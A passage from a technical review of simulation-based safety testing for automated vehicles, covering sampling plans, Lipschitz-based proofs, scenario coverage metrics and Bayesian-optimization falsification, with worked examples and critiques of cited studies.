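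*Systematic Testing* tested two object detectors at 1,000 Halton points, using one countryside background and one model of car. SqueezeDet had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right, and YOLO had one for cars on the far left. Dreossi and colleagues argue that sequences like Halton's expose isolated errors that uniform random sampling would have trouble finding. They did not compare the results with a random sample, so the study shows that 1,000 evenly spread points can reveal blind spots in a small space, but not whether 1,000 random points would have done as well.

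*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of choosing values for 14 parameters of generated road pictures, including the background, the number and positions of the cars, and the brightness. In 10,000 attempts, uniform random sampling found 103 pictures that SqueezeDet got wrong, Halton sampling found 287, and a sampler that concentrated on the features of earlier errors found 329.

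Halton sampling's advantage over random sampling is odd, because both methods are meant to represent the same space. In a long run, both should find errors at the same rate, equal to the failing share of the space. With about 103 errors expected, chance would rarely move the count by more than 20 or 30. A count of 287 suggests that the Halton points were uneven at this sample size (the fourteenth dimension uses the fourteenth prime, 43, as its base), or that the two samplers handled discrete parameters such as the background differently. The same study gives an average time per error of 30 seconds for random sampling and 92 seconds for Halton. For these times to fit the counts, a Halton attempt would have to take more than eight times as long as a random one. The study's explanation, that more diverse errors need more attempts, contradicts the counts. These numbers are poor evidence that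 a Halton search has a higher detection rate.

The researchers also retrained the detector on its errors and searched again, using random sampling. Collecting enough errors took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. They stopped the fourth round after more than 50 hours. They called the growing effort an informal measure of increasing assurance. It was informal because no rule had fixed in advance how much effort would be enough.

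*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) combined this work in an open toolkit. The user describes the parameter space directly or in Scenic, a language for writing scenarios with probability distributions. VerifAI then picks points, runs them in a simulator and computes a margin. Its passive samplers, which include uniform random and Halton sampling, ignore earlier results, while its active samplers use them to direct the search. In the best-known example, an active sampler found that a neural network failed to detect traffic cones when the car behind them was orange, so the test car changed lanes too late and crashed. The search could find this failure only because the car's colour was one of the parameters.

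Later work mostly extended the toolkit's scenarios and searches. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) took Scenic and VerifAI from simulation to real-world tests. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) added road users that react to each other, parallel simulation and searches against several requirements at once. *ScenicProver* (2025) turned to probabilistic verification of systems with learned components. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) used Halton sampling as a baseline, with five samples per image, and called such passive sampling inefficient. That criticism is fair if the aim is to collect errors, but a directed search may leave large parts of the space untested, which would rule out a proof that no failure exists.

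### A proof from a limit on the rate of change

Suppose that the margin cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of distance:

$$|\rho(x)-\rho(y)|\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert_\infty\quad\text{for all }x,y\in X .$$

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous, with constant $L$. Every point $x$ lies within the dispersion $h$ of some simulated point $x_i$, so its margin is at least $\rho(x_i)-Lh$. If every observed margin exceeds $Lh$, the margin is positive everywhere and no counterexample exists.

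In the invented example, let $L$ be 10 metres per unit and let the smallest observed margin be 1 metre. With $k$ cell-centred values per axis, the condition is $10/(2k) < 1$. Five values make the two sides equal, so six are needed. In five dimensions that is $6^5 = 7{,}776$ simulations, or about five and a half days. In ten dimensions it is $6^{10}$, or about 60 million simulations, which would take 115 years on one computer. Zhang and colleagues call full coverage of a scenario space practically impossible because of its size, and this arithmetic supports their claim except when there are few parameters.

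The number of simulations needed also depends on the result. If the smallest margin turns out to be 0.5 metres, the grid needs 11 values per axis, or 161,051 simulations. The testers can't know the smallest margin in advance, so a plan for such a proof has to allow for refining the grid.

$L$ must cover the combined effect of all the parameters, because the largest-coordinate distance lets them all move at once. If each of five parameters can change the margin by 10 metres per unit, their joint effect can reach 50 metres per unit. The grid then needs 26 values per axis, or nearly 12 million simulations. Knowing the separate rates can also reduce the number of simulations. Suppose $L$ is 10 metres per unit, with vehicle speed contributing 6 and each of the other four parameters contributing 1. Ten values of speed and three of each other parameter keep the possible drop at 6/20 + 4/6 = 0.97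 metres, just under the observed 1 metre, with only 810 simulations.

Random points can support the same argument, but they require many more simulations. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) bounds the chance that random samples leave a gap by dividing the space into cells and adding up each cell's chance of staying empty. In the example, two points in the same cell can lie a full cell width apart, so the cells must be narrower than 0.1. That gives $11^5 = 161{,}051$ cells, and filling all of them with 95% confidence takes about 2.4 million simulations by this bound, compared with the 7,776 that the grid needed.

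Several verification methods reduce the cost by adapting to the results. A point with margin $\rho(x_i)$ clears everything closer than $\rho(x_i)/L$, so a comfortable pass clears a large neighbourhood and leaves fewer points to run nearby. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) uses a condition of this regional kind to prove that a system settles down, with fewer samples than even spacing requires. *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* (2015) covers the set of starting states with balls, simulates from the centre of each and enlarges the result until it contains every run that could start in the ball. A theorem then guarantees that a verdict of "safe" is correct. ("Discrepancy" there means the distance between neighbouring runs.)

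Adapting to the results doesn't remove the exponential growth with dimension. *ModelGuard* (2021) rules out a neighbourhood around each sampled setting of a model's parameters, but uses a probabilistic bound on coverage because the exact calculation does not scale. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) bounds the number of balls of radius $\epsilon$ needed to cover a set of diameter $D$ in $d$ dimensions by $(2D/\epsilon)^d$. Halving the radius multiplies this bound by 32 in five dimensions and by 1,024 in ten.

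### Hungar's criterion

In *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, Hardi Hungar of the German Aerospace Center proposed a stopping rule for scenario exploration. He starts with a finite list of logical scenarios and accepts that simulation can run only a tiny fraction of the concrete ones. Under his rule, an exploration procedure keeps adding tests until the set of tests already run meets a condition that makes it sufficient to assert that the system is safe.

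The inference rests on two assumptions, one about the system's inner workings and one about how the safety of a traffic situation can be expressed mathematically. Hungar calls both reasonable, but his abstract states them only in these general terms. For the covering argument to work, the measure of safety must change gradually as the traffic situation does, which is true of closest distance but not of a yes/no verdict. The system must also respond similarly to similar situations, or the testers must know where its response changes abruptly.

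Conventional control software can satisfy such a condition. A tester who knows that the braking system of Dreossi and colleagues uses its camera only beyond 30 metres can divide the space at that distance and apply a separate rate limit on each side, so the jump at the boundary violates neither limit. A tester cannot find such a boundary by reading a neural network's code.

In 2021 Hungar was still elaborating, implementing and testing the concept. *Verifying Safety of Safety-Critical Systems With Rare Events via Optimistic Optimization* (Henning-Günther, Grujic and colleagues, 2025), from the same centre, also divides the parameter space into regions, with finer divisions where the simulations look dangerous. It uses these regions to estimate the probability of a critical event and test whether it is below a set limit, so a system can pass this test despite rare failures. The method needs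 a probability distribution over the parameters, but not a known $L$. Like the covering argument, it assumes that repeating a scenario gives the same result.

### When detection switches on and off

The argument's first premise, that a finite Lipschitz constant $L$ exists, may not hold for a system with a camera. In the earlier case of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the margin drops by 16 metres over an arbitrarily small change in contrast, so no finite $L$ exists. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* makes the same exception to its own certificate, which covers only models that change gradually, so a wall "escapes by not being Lipschitz at all".

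Applying the argument anyway produces a false proof. The cell-centred grid with six values per axis includes sun elevations of 0.25 and 0.417 but none between them. If the failing band runs from 0.30 to 0.40, all 7,776 simulations pass. If their smallest margin is 1 metre, a tester who believes that $L$ is 10 will conclude that no counterexample exists, although the system fails in a thousandth of the space.

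Results from real classifiers suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Dreossi and colleagues interpolated between the results for their 1,000 sampled pictures to predict the results for 300 new ones. The predictions were wrong for 8.7% of the new pictures with AlexNet and 17.3% with Inception-v3, even though 1,000 points in three dimensions is as many as a grid with ten values per axis. Interpolating yes/no answers is a crude test, and both classifiers are old, but anyone who wants to rely on neighbouring results for a newer detector should run the same check.

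One possible fix is to apply the coverage argument to the detector's confidence instead of the margin. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the lowest observed confidence is 0.8. If the confidence can change by at most 3 per unit, six values per axis are again enough. If it can change by 30 per unit, the grid needs 51 values per axis, or 345 million points. Rendering a picture takes much less computation than simulating a drive, but not so little that a grid of that size becomes attractive. The provable limit on how fast the confidence can change is also likely to be high for a deep network, because the usual method multiplies together the largest possible amplification of every layer.

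### When samples supply the rate limit

Where no limit is known, testers may be tempted to measure it. The obvious estimate is the steepest change between any two simulated points,

$$\hat L=\max_{i\ne j}\frac{|\rho(x_i)-\rho(x_j)|}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert_\infty}.$$

This estimate cannot exceed the true $L$ and is usually lower, so the error makes it easier to claim safety. Suppose that outside the failing region the margin depends only on vehicle speed, and falls by 3 metres from the lowest speed to the highest. If all 7,776 grid points pass, the estimate is about 3. This implies that the margin can drop by only 0.25 metres between grid points, so the proof appears to hold easily.

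A true $L$ does exist if the sudden switch is replaced with a steep slope. If the margin falls steadily from +1.6 metres at a sun elevation of 0.25 to −0.3 at 0.30, the slope is 38 metres per unit. Even ten times the estimated $L$ would be too low. The samples missed the slope for the same reason that they missed the failure, so they cannot be used to rule out such a slope. An estimated $L$ is useful for deciding where to simulate next, but a claim that relies on one should be identified as such and should not be called a proof.

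A limit can come from physics instead. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared from speed $v$ needs $v^2/14$ metres to stop, so near 14 metres per second, each extra metre per second adds about 2 metres to the stopping distance. If the speed ranges from 8 to 14 metres per second, stopping distance changes by at most 12 metres over the whole scaled axis. This holds only while the camera detects the pedestrian in time, which suggests testing the braking and the camera separately. If light, rain and contrast affect only the camera, replacing it with a perfect one leaves just the two speeds to vary. At $L = 10$ and a smallest margin of 1 metre, 36 simulations would prove the braking part safe. The real camera then needs its own search over the parameters that change the picture.

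For the camera, an even sample still supports a weaker claim that does not require $L$. If every point of a sample with dispersion $h$ passes, no cube wider than $2h$ can consist entirely of failures, because every such cube contains a simulated point. The grid of 7,776 points rules out all-failing cubes wider than a sixth of the range in all five parameters. It does not rule out smaller failing regions, or mostly failing regions of any size that contain at least one passing grid point.

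## Measuring how much of the space has been covered

The width of the largest cube in which every scenario fails and that a sample could have missed accurately describes the sample's coverage, but most test reports give a percentage instead. In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) reviewed the measures in use and sorted them by two requirements from earlier work by Alexander and colleagues: the measure should be a percentage, and a real test campaign should be able to reach 100%. Since the space is continuous and the sample is finite, any measure that can reach 100% has to count some untested points as covered. The measures differ mainly in which untested points they count.

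### Bins and combinations of bins

The simplest measure divides each parameter's range into bins and counts the bins that contain at least one simulated value. If parameter $j$ has $N_j$ bins and the simulations fill $T_j$ of them, the score for $n$ parameters is

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{T_j}{N_j}.$$

*Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* uses this score. Its five parameters have 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 bins, and its 1,024 simulations filled every bin, which the paper reports as "100% parameter space coverage". But the bins can be combined in 15,120 ways, and 1,024 simulations can cover at most 6.8% of those combinations. Nine well-chosen simulations would have been enough for the same score, because no parameter has more than nine bins.

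Counting combinations is the obvious repair. For $t$-way coverage, testers take every set of $t$ parameters, list all combinations of their bins, and report the share that occurs in at least one simulation:

$$C_t=\frac{\text{number of different }t\text{-way combinations simulated}}{\sum_{|S|=t}\ \prod_{j\in S}N_j}.$$

Here $S$ runs over the sets of $t$ parameters. The invented example has five parameters with ten bins each. There are ten ways to choose three of the five parameters, and each choice has 1,000 combinations of bins, which gives 10,000 three-way combinations.

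In a hypothetical set of ten simulations, the first sets all five scaled parameters to 0.05, the second sets them all to 0.15, and so on up to 0.95.

| Measure | Covered | Possible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-parameter bins | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Two-way combinations | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Three-way combinations | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Cells of the full grid | 10 | 100,000 | 0.01% |

Every ten-point Latin hypercube has the same low scores as these diagonal points, because no two of its points share a bin on any axis. The hidden fault depends on sun, rain and contrast together, so the three-way score is the relevant one. Ten random points would have about a 1% chance of finding the fault.

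With five parameters of ten bins each, full three-way coverage needs at least 1,000 simulations, because any three parameters have 1,000 combinations of bins. A plan with 1,331 simulations is easy to construct. Each parameter gets eleven values, labelled 0 to 10, and each simulation corresponds to one of the $11^3$ quadratics $a+bx+cx^2$ whose coefficients are whole numbers from 0 to 10. The five parameters are set by the quadratic's values at $x=0,1,2,3,4$, each replaced by its remainder after division by 11. For any three of these points and any three labels, exactly one quadratic takes those labels at those points, so every three-way combination occurs exactly once. Since there are only ten bins, testers can replace the eleventh label with any other wherever it appears.

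If the simulated values are the bin centres, every band 0.1 wide contains one of them. These 1,331 simulations (22 hours) are therefore certain to find the invented fault, wherever its bands lie. The Halton sequence needed 21,600 simulations for the same guarantee, and the full grid needed 100,000.

The guarantee depends on the fault involving no more than three parameters. In *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tu, Suo and colleagues write that the method assumes interactions of at most $t$ parameters cause most faults. If the invented fault also required vehicle speed to be in a band 0.1 wide, the same plan would have about a one-in-eight chance of finding it, and full four-way coverage would take at least 10,000 simulations. A camera fault could plausibly depend on light, rain, contrast, distance and viewing angle all at once. Even so, according to Mühlenstädt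 and Bause (2026) in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, coverage arguments usually cover only single parameters or interactions of two or three.

### Occupied cells on a logarithmic scale

The share of occupied cells in the full grid takes all interactions into account, but it stays close to zero. In the invented example, 3,000 simulations fill at most 3% of the 100,000 cells. Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, therefore used logarithms. If $N_c$ of $l$ cells contain a point, their score, called cell occupancy, is

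$$H_c=\frac{\log N_c}{\log l}.$$

Two goals for a coverage score are that it never falls when testers add a simulation and that it stays easy to interpret in many dimensions. Star discrepancy, which earlier work used as a coverage score, fails the first condition because an extra point can make a sample less evenly spread.

The ten diagonal points have a cell occupancy of $\log 10/\log 100{,}000 = 0.2$. With 317 occupied cells, 0.3% of the total, the score passes 0.5. Reading that score as half the space overstates coverage by a factor of more than 150. The logarithm is harmless inside a search algorithm, which only has to compare regions, but a report should also give the number of occupied cells.

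### Weighting the bins by exposure

All of these measures give a rare combination of heavy rain and low sun as much weight as a dry midday. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, weight each bin by how often its conditions occur. If $f$ is the probability density of a parameter in real driving, a test value that represents the section from $a$ to $b$ contributes

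$$\int_a^b f(x)\,dx .$$

K-means clustering determines the sections, placing each test value at the centre of a group of likely values and keeping the spread within each group small. In two scenarios based on recorded traffic at an intersection, this method required 83% and 76% fewer test cases than an even division with the same weighted variance.

Two proposed acceptance criteria could also serve as stopping rules. The first is a minimum coverage, such as 99.73%, the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of the mean. The second limits the variance within each section, since a single test value has to represent the whole section. Without this limit, a tester could reach full coverage with a few very wide sections.

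An illustrative rule combines the two. Let $r=1/j$, where $j$ is the number of equal sections of a uniform distribution that would leave the same variance. The required coverage is then

$$1-\frac{1}{250\,r+10}.$$

A division into 50 equal sections has $r=0.02$ and needs 93.3% coverage. Weissensteiner and Stettinger call $r$ the residual risk, but it measures how coarse the division is. They state that their criteria describe the depth of testing and do not give the probability of an accident.

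Exposure weighting directs effort to common conditions, so testing can miss failures in rare ones. A threshold of 99.73% lets testers leave out conditions that make up 0.27% of driving. If the failing combination of sun, rain and contrast makes up 0.1%, testers can meet the threshold without ever testing it. Combinations are also a problem because the 2023 version of this measure treats each parameter separately, as de Gelder and colleagues point out. The 2024 paper models one pair jointly, the sideways position and heading of another road user, and otherwise mostly assumes independence.

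Weissensteiner and Stettinger also cite an experiment by Mori and colleagues in which particular ways of dividing a parameter range could not support a safety argument. They caution that the experiment concerned only perception. That focus makes it more relevant to a camera-based system.

### Coverage as a model's confidence

Tu and colleagues avoid bins altogether. Their method, GUARD, fits a Gaussian process, a surrogate model that gives every untested point $x$ a predicted margin $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The estimated probability of a pass is

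$$P(\text{pass at }x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A point counts as covered if the model gives either a pass or a failure a probability of at least $\alpha$. Everything else is unknown. GUARD chooses the next simulation where the uncertainty is large or the predicted margin is close to zero, so the budget goes mostly to the border between passing and failing.

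Lowering $\alpha$ enlarges the covered region without any new simulations, so a coverage figure can't be interpreted without knowing $\alpha$. Tu and colleagues used $\alpha=0.7$ for their main comparison, so their coverage figures include points where the model's estimated chance of being wrong is as high as 30%.

The model also has to suit the system. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure of safety must be smooth enough for a Gaussian process. That is doubtful when detection switches on and off. In the invented example, 1,000 uniform random simulations have a 37% chance of missing the fault. If they miss it, all the observed margins are positive, and the data give the model no reason to be less certain inside the failing bands than outside them. Coverage could then approach 100% with the failing region classified as passing with high confidence.

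### Whether every type of scenario has appeared

All these measures start from a template that somebody has written. If nobody thought of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, full coverage of the existing templates will not include one.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, base their stopping rule on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random picture cards someone must buy to complete a set. They sort recorded driving into scenario types, such as "lane change" or "cut-in", and count how often each occurs. They then add an imaginary unseen type with a chosen probability $p_{\text{new}}$ and scale down the probabilities of the others so that the total remains 1. They use repeated random draws to estimate how many samples, $S$, it takes to see every type, including the imaginary one, with a chosen probability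 $\tau$. If the recordings contain more than $S$ samples and no new type has appeared, data collection can stop.

In the main example, 50,000 samples of highway driving, drawn from an invented distribution, contain 45 types. For $p_{\text{new}}=0.0001$ and $\tau=0.99$, the calculation gives $S=46{,}561$, which is below 50,000, so the list of types counts as complete. For a type ten times rarer, $S$ is 512,982 and collection has to continue.

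The number of known types barely changes the number of draws needed when the imaginary type is much rarer than the rest. The chance of missing the imaginary type in $S$ independent draws is $(1-p_{\text{new}})^S$, which for $p_{\text{new}}=0.001$ falls to 5% at $S=2{,}995$. The repeated draws gave $S=2{,}991$ with 15 known types and $S=3{,}001$ with 45.

The 99% in the example is the probability that this much data would have contained every type if a type with a probability of 0.0001 or more existed. Hauer and colleagues overstate the result when they interpret it as a 99% probability that no such type remains unseen.

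The calculation also requires independent, unbiased samples, and scenarios recorded one after another on the same wet evening are not independent. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. They add that $p_{\text{new}}$ and $\tau$ are hard to choose in advance, and that the number of types can depend on the clustering method used to sort the recordings. They leave open whether each known type has been tested enough.

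### What happened in the run

A simulation can start with the requested parameters and still not test what the testers intended, for instance if the car stops behind a lorry before it reaches the pedestrian. Mühlenstädt and Bause therefore measure coverage from the traffic that occurred in the simulation. They represent each moment as a graph whose nodes are road users and whose edges record who is following, alongside or oncoming. They then compute the share of nodes that are part of predefined patterns, such as two cars in one lane with a third in the next. The basic graph leaves out light and rain, so a perception test would have to add them.

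Testers can also measure coverage inside the driving system. Neuron coverage, which de Gelder and colleagues include in their review, is the share of a neural network's neurons that at least one test activates. It doesn't measure whether the network responds correctly, since a neuron can be active even when the network fails to detect a pedestrian.

The gap between request and result is widest in simulators built on world models, which are neural networks that generate how a scene continues. A tester may ask for a pedestrian on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with only cars. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, keep separate accounts of the bins that testers requested, $\Omega_{\text{req}}$, the bins that occurred, $\Omega_{\text{real}}$, and the bins that valid runs support, $\Omega_{\text{valid}}$:

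$$C_{\text{req}\to\text{real}}=\frac{|\Omega_{\text{real}}\cap\Omega_{\text{req}}|}{|\Omega_{\text{req}}|},\qquad
C_{\text{valid}}=\frac{|\Omega_{\text{valid}}\cap\Omega_{\text{req}}|}{|\Omega_{\text{req}}|}.$$

A third ratio, $|\Omega_{\text{valid}}|/|\Omega_{\text{real}}|$, gives the share of realized bins with valid evidence. If testers request 20 bins, 16 of them are realized, and 12 of those have valid evidence, then the first ratio is 80% and valid coverage is 60%.

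Cui and colleagues applied this accounting to DriveArena, a simulator that generates the camera pictures. They made 360 requests, combining two driving systems, two run lengths and six descriptions of the conditions, such as "night rain occlusion". Of these, 304 produced complete runs and 56 only partial ones. Run length made a large difference for one of the systems, UniAD, which completed 84 of 90 runs at 5 seconds but only 58 of 90 at 7.5 seconds. In the longer runs with the default cloudy weather, the simulator left partial files but UniAD never responded, so a count of requests would have included tests in which UniAD was not driving. The study did not evaluate how well the pictures followed their reference images, so the 304 complete runs are not evidence that the pictures showed the requested conditions, such as night.

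Validity matters even more. In a separate set of 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator, Cui and colleagues classed 690 as artefacts. For example, an emergency stop at a gap in the road map shows nothing about the driving system. In a check of 141 events, the artefact labels matched perfectly, but only 41% of all labels matched exactly, mainly because of disagreement over which failures were duplicates.

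### Why a flat curve may mislead

Cui and colleagues also propose stopping when the growth in valid coverage and the number of new kinds of failure both fall below set limits over a recent window of runs. The uncertainty interval for the failure probability must also be narrow enough, artefacts must be rare, and every required bin must be covered. On a pool of runs constructed to imitate a world model's output, a simpler version of the rule without the interval condition stopped after 66 runs when their own method chose the order, and after 109 when coverage alone determined it.

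Choosing the riskiest runs first also led to an early stop, although those runs covered only a narrow region. The curve flattened because the selection kept returning to the same kind of run. The directed search in the invented example favours high vehicle speeds, so its curve could also flatten once it has filled the high-speed bins. Adding a batch of uniform random simulations checks for this with little extra computation. If they fill new bins at once, the search was stuck in one region.

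Coarse bins also flatten the coverage curve. In the invented example, 70 uniform random simulations have a 97% chance of filling all 50 single-parameter bins, after which coverage can't grow, but only a 7% chance of finding the fault. Waiting for new kinds of failure adds little protection, since a run of 100 random simulations misses the failing region entirely 90% of the time.

The condition on the uncertainty interval is harder to satisfy by accident. If no run fails, narrowing the interval to one percentage point takes about 300 runs, the same number the share claim required. However, the usual calculation requires a confirmatory sample, and choosing runs by risk or coverage does not produce one.

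Testers also cannot easily set a threshold for the curve itself. In their review, de Gelder and colleagues describe a measure in which testers count the different sequences of manoeuvres in recorded driving and wait for the count to level off. Because the final level is unknown, testers cannot calculate what percentage of it the recordings contain. Another measure estimates the final level by fitting a standard growth curve to the data, which gives a percentage that is valid only if the count keeps following that curve.

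### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Coverage and the number of failures found both tend to rise with the number of simulations, so a fair comparison gives every method the same number. Tu and colleagues tested a motion planner, the software that decides how the car moves, in ten scenarios with five parameters each. They gave each method 1,000 simulations and used it to label untested points as pass, fail or unknown. Two-way and three-way testing, for example, applied a simulated point's result to untested points that shared a combination of parameter values with it. The researchers interpolated a finer grid to get the reference results.

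| Method | Coverage | Failing region correctly labelled | Predicted passes that were failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |
| Three-way testing | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| Two-way testing | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |

GUARD had the highest coverage and identified the most failures. Two-way testing came within about two percentage points of GUARD's coverage but identified less than half as much of the failing region. The grid identified as much of that region as two-way testing did, with lower coverage. When Tu and colleagues raised the budget from 200 to 1,000 simulations, GUARD's coverage and accuracy both rose. The methods that use bins also gained coverage, but their accuracy improved slowly or not at all.

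These failures were also fairly common (GUARD itself estimated the reference planner's failing share at 18.5%), and the planner did not interpret camera images. Results for a rare perception fault may therefore be less favourable.

Adimoolam and colleagues offer better evidence that coverage helps a search. Their algorithm splits the space into boxes with different average margins, samples unoccupied cells with a preference for low margins and poorly covered boxes, and then searches locally from the best points. They ran it from four random starts on each of two control systems, an engine controller and an automatic transmission, and it found a counterexample all eight times. Random sampling of unoccupied cells succeeded only twice, both times on the engine, and a search guided only by the margin succeeded twice, both times on the transmission. Eight runs are few, and neither system has a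 camera, but coverage evidently helped the search escape places where the margin had stopped improving.

Cui and colleagues got less encouraging results when they compared rules for selecting 100 of the 1,219 recorded events. Selecting for coverage tied for the highest coverage score, 0.243, but gave only 17 valid failures, compared with 15 from random selection. Selecting for risk gave 100 valid failures and a coverage score of 0.092. A rule that combined coverage with risk and realism, and penalised artefacts and duplicates, gave 99 failures and a coverage score of 0.229. All these rules chose from finished runs that already had scores for risk and realism, which is much easier than finding failures in an unexplored space.

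Coverage may be more useful for finding different kinds of failure. In the constructed pool, selecting for coverage found 47 valid failures spanning all six kinds, while selecting for realism found 70 of only three kinds. Part of this advantage is built in, because the coverage score includes the kind of failure as a feature.

Coverage can fall as tests become more demanding. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, simulated pedestrians with different levels of decision-making. When there were few pedestrians, the more capable ones stepped into the car's path more often but produced lower situation coverage, partly because each test ended as soon as one did so. The study did not record whether the car passed the tests, so it shows only that more useful tests can produce lower coverage.

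A coverage threshold is most useful for rejecting a test campaign. If a report claims that a camera copes with combinations of light and rain, two-way coverage of only 10% is reason enough to dismiss the claim. If three-way coverage is full, results are repeatable, and all simulations are run at bin centres and pass, then no fault exists that depends on three or fewer parameters and occurs whenever each of them lies within a band at least one bin wide. At 95% coverage that conclusion is not justified, because the missing combinations may be the ones that fail. Even full coverage does not bound the share of scenarios that fail, and bounding it requires a confirmatory sample.

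Testers can also meet a threshold by choosing wider bins. The ten diagonal simulations have a three-way coverage of 1% with ten bins per parameter, but 25% with two.

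## Bayesian optimization and rules for stopping it

Bayesian optimization is a directed search that uses the results of earlier simulations, including near misses, to choose the next one, whereas a coverage plan can fix all its simulations in advance. The search fits a surrogate model to the margins observed so far, uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to pick the next simulation, and then refits the model. GUARD, the coverage method of Tu and colleagues, uses the same kind of model. Testers can also use the model to decide when to stop, ending the search when it gives a low probability that a failure exists anywhere in the parameter space, but this rule is only as reliable as the model.

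### How the method works

The search begins with a small, evenly spread sample. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb of two to five points per parameter, which means 10 to 25 simulations in the invented example.

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process. It treats the margins at any set of points as jointly normal, with a correlation that fades as the points move apart. In a common version, the covariance between the margins at $x$ and $x'$ is

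$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac12\sum_j\frac{(x_j-x'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the margin before any simulation. The length scale $\ell_j$ is roughly the distance over which the margin can change appreciably along parameter $j$. Let $m$ be the margin expected beforehand, $y$ the list of observed margins, $K$ the table of covariances between the simulated points, and $k_x$ the list of covariances between those points and a new point $x$. The prediction at $x$ and its variance are

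$$\mu(x)=m+k_x^{\top}K^{-1}(y-m),\qquad \sigma^2(x)=s^2-k_x^{\top}K^{-1}k_x .$$

Suppose $m$ is 2 metres, $s$ is 1 metre, $\ell$ is 0.2, and the only simulation so far gave a margin of 0.8 metres. At a distance of 0.1 from that point, the model predicts 0.94 metres with a standard deviation of 0.47. At a distance of 0.5, it predicts 1.95 metres with a standard deviation of almost 1, which is nearly the same as its prediction without the simulation. Testers rarely know the length scales, so the software normally picks the values that make the observed margins most probable.

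An acquisition function then scores the candidate points, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the next simulation. A popular choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a simulation at $x$ would lower the best margin so far, $\rho_{\min}$, counting any higher result as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=(\rho_{\min}-\mu)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\rho_{\min}-\mu}{\sigma},$$

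where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the best margin found so far is 0.8 metres. The model predicts a margin of 1.0 metre for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and 1.5 metres for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 1.0 metre.

| | $z$ | Expected improvement | Chance of a negative margin |
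|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −0.2 × 0.023 + 0.1 × 0.054 ≈ 0.001 | practically zero |
| B | −0.7 | −0.7 × 0.242 + 1.0 × 0.312 ≈ 0.14 | 7% |

The search simulates B, although A has the lower predicted margin. That is the right choice for falsification, because A's predicted margin is ten standard deviations above zero and B's is only one and a half.

Other acquisition functions strike the balance differently. The lower confidence bound picks the point with the smallest $\mu-\beta\sigma$, where the testers choose $\beta$. Probability of improvement picks the point most likely to have a margin below a target, which can be zero. Thompson sampling draws one random function from the surrogate and picks the point where that function is lowest. In each case, the testers simulate the chosen point, add the margin to the data and refit the model. *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical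 Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) keeps this loop but replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network and trains a second network to generate the tests.

### Results on falsification problems

*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022) tested Bayesian optimization on benchmark control systems, including an automatic transmission and an F-16 aircraft. The problems had 2 to 40 parameters. Each method had 20 attempts per problem, with up to 1,000 simulations per attempt.

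The study compared plain Bayesian optimization with two refinements. TuRBO fits its surrogate only within a box around the best point found, and the box grows when the search succeeds and shrinks when it fails. πBO multiplies the acquisition function by a weight based on the tester's guess about where failures lie, and the influence of that guess fades as simulations accumulate. The guess used here favoured the ends of each parameter's range. The study also tested a line search with no surrogate and a baseline that alternates between corners of the space and uniform random points.

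The main comparison covers 24 problems, leaving out those that every method solved quickly and those that defeated them all. The average success rates, worked out from the results for each problem, are:

| Method | 13 problems the baseline always solved | 11 problems it mostly missed | All 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuRBO with lower confidence bound | 79% | 80% | 79% |
| Line search | 91% | 65% | 79% |
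| πBO | 93% | 40% | 69% |
| Plain Bayesian optimization | 97% | 16% | 60% |
| Corners and random points | 100% | 9% | 58% |

Ramezani and colleagues recommend TuRBO for hard problems based on the middle column. But they sorted the problems by whether the baseline could solve them, which also puts plain Bayesian optimization at a disadvantage. In many dimensions, a Gaussian process's uncertainty is highest at the edges of the space, so the plain method keeps simulating there, much as the baseline does. Over all 24 problems, TuRBO still beats plain Bayesian optimization by about 20 percentage points, but the line search does as well as TuRBO without using a surrogate.

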